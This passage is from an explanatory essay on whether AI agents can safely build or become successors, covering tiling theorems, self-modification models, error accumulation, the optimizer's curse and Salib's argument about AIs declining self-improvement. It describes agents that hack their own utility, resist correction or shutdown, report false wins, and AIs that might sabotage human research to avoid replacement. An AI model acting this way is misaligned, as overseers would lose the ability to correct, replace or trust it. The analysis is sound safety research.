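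A UDT 1.0 agent can't disagree with itself in this way, because both of its selves judge each response from the same prior and count the response's effect on the prediction. They can fail to coordinate only because they have low expectations of each other, as in the button game. Under the five conditions in the table, a UDT 1.0 agent's trust in its own judgement therefore extends to a successor with the same judgement. A CDT agent's trust does not extend to such a successor when the agent can still influence a prediction that its later self will treat as fixed.

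Christiano's argument requires less trust from us if X meets conditions like these, because X then has no reason to install an unfamiliar kind of agent. If X is instead a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors, we would have to accept its judgement that an agent unlike itself should take over.

### Agents that are still calculating

All three theorems take the agent's prior as given and assume that the agent can calculate expected values from it. An agent that improves its estimates as it calculates, such as a logical inductor, faces Dai's problem of committing too early, because its early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that lets later calculations override its early beliefs unless it has a reason not to, and they use another counterfactual mugging to show when it would have such a reason.

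Omega uses a biased coin, with every degree of bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the real one. As before, it asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails. If eight practice tosses all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 9/10, and a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $10 = $1. If ten all land heads, the probability is 11/12, and the expected value is about −$0.83.

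Suppose that when the real toss comes up tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then use those tosses, as it should use the second bit in the earlier mugging, and pay after eight heads but refuse after ten. If Omega instead bases the chance of the prize on how often the agent would pay across all possible runs of practice tosses, the agent should always pay, because its willingness to pay after ten heads also raises its chance of winning when the practice tosses go differently.

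In the first version, an earlier agent is content with a later self that learns from the practice tosses, and in the second it wants a later self that ignores them. Demski and colleagues would like a limited agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way. It would act on a result if doing so had a negligible effect on what would happen had the calculation come out differently.

Demski and colleagues haven't found a way to build this. A UDT agent needs a list of possible observations, and it isn't clear what an agent observes when it has only thought for longer. They propose treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation. But a statement listing every probability a logical inductor currently assigns is far longer than any statement it assigns a probability to, so it assigns no probabilities to its own possible states of belief. Sam Eisenstat has devised a modified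 inductor that handles these long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would yield a tiling theorem, including that an agent confident of a general claim should be correspondingly confident of each instance.

In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), as an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treats rewrites as a separate class of actions whose effects are known with certainty. In the second, every action has some chance, by the agent's own estimate, of disrupting its later calculations. This covers both accidental self-damage and deliberate self-reprogramming. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. This could help in the button game. If the first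 self could leave a note saying it had pressed green, the second would press green too, and the first could count on that.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous and unreviewed manuscript, tries to relax the strongest assumption of Theorem 3. It lets the agent undervalue its later self's choice by some gap, which shrinks as the agent learns. It is easy to check that the agent will then prefer a rewrite by at most the size of the gap, just as the agent that was only 90% sure of green would pay at most $1. The manuscript also claims that the gap shrinks to zero on average over time. One argument for this requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often.

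In all of these theorems, the trusting agent and the trusted agent share a prior and a utility function. People deciding whether to build X don't share its prior and may not share its preferences. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, outlines Demski's recent work on a version of this problem in its profile *Abram Demski*. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

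## Successors chosen by agents that make mistakes

The agents in the tiling theorems always take the option they rate highest. Any real agent will sometimes take a slightly worse one, or rate an option a little too highly. An error that is harmless in everyday decisions can be damaging when the agent chooses a successor, as in the earlier example of the overconfident agent.

### Agents that always choose the best option

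*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too.

In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world, chooses the policy it will follow from the next step on, and then observes what happens. It can choose any policy that it can name, such as any computer program, so every step is a chance to install a successor. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and later utility counts for less:

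total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an agent can get at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, by getting 1 at every step.

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose the agent gets an average utility of 0.6 per step, or 6 in total, by playing properly, and an agent with no interest in winning would get 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future.

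| Agent | How it values the future | Value of carrying on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on choosing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the command will change its choices | 6 | 1 |

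The hedonistic agent types the command. It may then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing the command because it doesn't realise this would affect how it plays, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent does not modify itself.

The main theorem is about realistic agents. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally, by the standard of the original utility function. The proof goes one handover at a time:

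1. Suppose the present policy makes the best choice at this step, and one of its options is a successor that would act badly after some observation.
2. The agent gives every observation some probability, so this flaw makes the successor worth less than the original policy.
3. Keeping the original policy is also an option, so the present policy doesn't install the flawed successor.
4. Whatever it does install therefore acts well at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice.

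The successor can still be bad in situations that will never arise. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, whereas this theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

The theorem assumes that the agent's modifications don't directly affect its utility or what it observes. This assumption is much like the fairness assumption. It excludes a predictor that reads the agent's code, so the CDT agent that rewrites itself before Newcomb's problem isn't a counterexample. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

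Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent protects its original goals even if its designers specified them incorrectly, so it will resist correction. If the designers meant it to revise its utility function as it learned, it will have an incentive to stop learning. This complicates Christiano's plan to build an agent that defers to people, because the agent has to value deference from the start. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent cheating in another way, by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

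### Agents that are nearly right

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) added small errors to the same model to test whether a nearly perfect agent would do itself almost no harm. They studied four imperfections: choosing options slightly worse than the best, having a slightly wrong utility function, having slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, and discounting the future too heavily. Of these, only errors in choosing can make the agent's losses grow over time.

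Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's choice at the start may fall short of the best by up to 0.01, out of a possible 10. It could then install a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and achieves nothing ever again. The loss from step 67 onwards is 10 by the standards of that time, but at the start it counts for only

0.9⁶⁶ × 10 ≈ 0.0096

which is within the permitted error. In general, if the first choice is within ε of the best, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

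ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

and Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In the example, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.9 at step 51 and the full 10 at step 67. If the agent couldn't modify itself and every choice it made was within 0.01 of the best, it would never be more than 0.01 short of the best it could still get.

If the agent always chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in total. That is 20 times what the careless agent can lose at first, but the maximum loss stays the same at every later step. By the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the agent picks only successors that are optimal by its own, slightly wrong, utility function, so they inherit the error without adding to it. Similarly, if the agent's probabilities for the next observation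 are off by at most 0.01, it can lose up to about 1.65, whether or not it can modify itself.

An impatient agent can lose a lot of value, but self-modification doesn't increase the loss, because the agent would make the same mistake without it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers seven perfect steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by perfect ones forever, since it values them at about 5.2 and 4.8. If the right discount factor is 0.95, the true values are about 6 and 14.

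These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every careless agent will decline so badly. The decline also matters only to someone who cares about later steps more than the agent's discounting implies, because the agent never loses more than ε in discounted value, measured from the start. But designers might care about the distant future and use discounting only to make planning manageable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error of 0.01 would still allow a successor that fails completely after 917 steps.

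The result is mixed for Christiano's argument. Small errors in X's values or its beliefs about the world needn't get worse from one successor to the next. But the agent in this model always knows exactly which policy it is installing. If X misjudged a successor's design and installed one worse than the best available, that would be an error in choosing, the kind that can grow. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew how error-prone it was would be more reluctant to modify itself. This knowledge might not help in their model, because the agent could make the same errors when thinking about how error-prone it is.

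### A long chain of successors

There is a simpler reason to worry about repeated handovers. Suppose each replacement has a 99% chance of preserving what matters about X, independently of the others. The chance that all of them preserve it is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% after ten replacements

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after a hundred

The chain would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each handover to have a 90% chance of surviving a hundred of them. A successor good enough for a single handover may therefore not be good enough for a long series.

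In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano gives several reasons to think the danger is smaller than such sums suggest. One is that there may be few large steps. He argues that bugs in AIs aren't catastrophic until AIs do most of the work of designing AI. After that, ten improvements of 30% each would multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13, and make the earlier work obsolete. He therefore thinks people should talk about tens of changes at most, not billions. Developers could save up small changes until they had a 30% improvement, and would lose less than a quarter of their speed by doing so. Christiano was forecasting that AI would take over its own design, and AI systems now do some of the programming work on their successors under human direction.

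The chain doesn't stop after ten steps, but the later designers would be much more capable than the first and might make fewer mistakes. If the risk of failure started at 1% and halved with each handover, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the chain became. But if greater capability also made successors harder to judge, the risk at each handover might not fall at all.

Christiano also points out that the failures of related changes are highly correlated. Suppose all of the 1% risk comes from one possible flaw in the method that X and its successors use to check their designs. If the flaw exists, the chain fails; otherwise, every handover succeeds. The chance of surviving a hundred handovers is then 99%, compared with 37% if the failures are independent.

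His other main reply is that earlier versions can check later ones, as when a supervisor can shut down its successor. If a check catches nine out of ten bad successors in time, each handover is 99.9% reliable and a hundred of them succeed about 90% of the time. Christiano thinks one unexpected situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several different supervisory systems at once. Checking should be particularly easy when the improvement is small, because the older system can consider the newer one's arguments and judge its finished work. He adds that bugs are most troublesome in computer security, where attackers search for rare weaknesses, whereas AI design generally has no such attacker.

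But if X and its successors share a flaw, the earlier version may be unable to detect it in the later one. Checking is most useful when the supervisor was built differently from the system it supervises, or when people who don't share the flaw do the checking.

### Why the best-looking successor disappoints

The 99% in this calculation is an estimate, like the 95% in the earlier example of an agent deciding whether to build a successor. If X arrives at it by judging many designs and picking the one that looks best, the estimate will tend to be too high.

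Suppose X compares ten designs that are equally good. It overrates some and underrates others. Its errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than one unit. X picks the design with the highest estimate, which it very likely overrated. On average, X will overrate the design it picks by about 1.54 units.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It shows that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and the same unit error, the average disappointment is 0.85. It grows with the number of options, reaching about 2.5 for a hundred, so considering more candidates for a successor makes the winner's score less reliable.

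The effect is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an average disappointment of 0.54 for three options spaced one unit apart and 0.07 when the spacing is three units. They had originally published 0.22 for the one-unit case because of a simulation error.

The curse can lead X to replace itself when it should not. Suppose X knows exactly how good it is, and all ten designs are one unit worse. Then there is an 82% chance that at least one will look better than X. If X takes its estimates at face value, it will usually replace itself with a worse agent while expecting an improvement.

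To avoid this, X has to take account of how good such designs usually are. Suppose the true quality of designs varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and X's errors have a standard deviation of 1 as well. Among designs that look two units better than average, some really are that good, but more are ordinary designs that X overrated. Their average quality is 1. In general:

corrected estimate = average + [s²/(s² + e²)] × (raw estimate − average)

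where s is the standard deviation of the designs' true quality and e is that of X's errors. When the two are equal, X should halve each design's apparent advantage. The best-looking of ten such designs will look about 2.18 units better than average, so X should expect 1.09, and on average that is what it gets.

X can pick the design with the highest corrected estimate without bringing back the curse. That estimate is already the average quality of designs that look this good to X, and X learns nothing more about a design from seeing that the others look worse. If the ten designs are all equally good and X knows it, then s is zero and X ignores the differences between its estimates.

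The correction can also change which design X picks. Suppose X estimates that an unfamiliar design is three units better than average, with a standard error of 2, and that a familiar one is two units better, with a standard error of 0.5. If s is 1, the corrected advantages are 0.6 and 1.6, so X should choose the familiar design. An agent that doesn't correct its estimates will tend to prefer the designs it understands least. Garrabrant's complaint about opacity therefore has some practical importance, because X itself may find Son of X hard to judge.

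Christiano's argument requires that A not overrate B in any predictable way. An agent whose errors average zero across all designs fails this requirement, since anyone can predict that it will overrate the one it picks. An agent that is calibrated about successors meets it, because its confidence is accurate even for a design it has picked from a long list. The argument therefore depends mostly on calibration. To be calibrated, X needs to know how good designs usually are and how large its errors are. If it thinks its standard error is 0.5 when it is really 1, then on average it will expect 1.74 from the design it picks out of the ten above and get 1.09. An agent that has never built a successor has little evidence about either number.

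### Deciding not to build one

An agent that properly accounts for its own mistakes may conclude that no available successor is worth the risk. In a paper published by Lawfare in May 2024, law professor Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would reach this conclusion. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the more common view that AIs probably will improve themselves.

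Salib starts from the standard argument that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous to people. He says the same argument applies to an AI thinking of building a more capable one. If the successor's goals differ from its maker's, it may compete with its maker for resources and win.

An AI could try to give its successor the same goals it has, but Salib thinks this is much harder than it sounds, because an AI may not pursue the goal its developers rewarded. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

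Suppose that developers rewarded an AI for making paperclips, and it came to value bending metal into the shape of paperclips. It trains a successor on the same reward. The successor finds that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. This is an improvement for the developers but a disaster for the first AI, which values bending. To pass on its real goals, the first AI would have to find them among billions of numerical parameters, which human researchers don't know how to do either. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent doesn't have this problem, because their model lets it choose its successor's policy or utility function directly.

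An AI might not benefit from copying itself exactly. If its goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy will try to bend the metal itself, so the copies will become rivals.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it learns to do three things: improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and make a successor share its goals. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest and securing the successor's goals is hardest. If so, an AI would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could do so safely. He predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability if the decision were left to the AIs. To support this order, he noted that GPT-4 could explain the risk but wasn't yet very good at machine learning research. GPT-4 dates from 2023, however, and this evidence doesn't show that a system able to explain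 a risk will act on it.

Competition might push AIs to improve themselves even if each would rather not. Salib replies that AIs may cooperate more easily than people do, since they might show each other their code or be copies of one another, and there would be few of them at first. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research to keep people from building their replacements.

Several readers of the shorter version Salib posted on the Alignment Forum objected that an AI can improve itself without putting a new agent in charge. It could buy faster processors, learn more about the world, train narrow tools, or run extra copies for short tasks and then delete them. Salib agrees that some of these changes are less risky, but expects them to bring smaller gains. Another reader suggested making small changes and keeping backups. Salib answers that once a change has altered the AI's goals,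 it won't want to restore the backup.

Another objection is that refusing to build a successor has risks too. Suppose an AI values carrying on undisturbed at 60, a loyal successor at 100 and a disloyal one at 0. If it thinks a successor has a 50% chance of being loyal, building one is worth 50, so it carries on. But if it believes there is a 90% chance that its developers will soon replace it with something that doesn't share its goals, carrying on is worth only 6, and it should build the successor. An AI could also try to build one without weighing the risk, as one commenter thought humans were already doing.

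Even an AI that holds back from building a successor for Salib's reasons is protecting its own goals, which may not be ours. Once it learns how to make a successor loyal to itself, it has no reason to wait. One commenter suspected that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would learn this sooner than one with complicated human values, so the AIs people had least reason to trust would be the first to build successors. Another doubted that a simpler goal would make much difference, because the hard part is getting a successor to reliably adopt any chosen goal.
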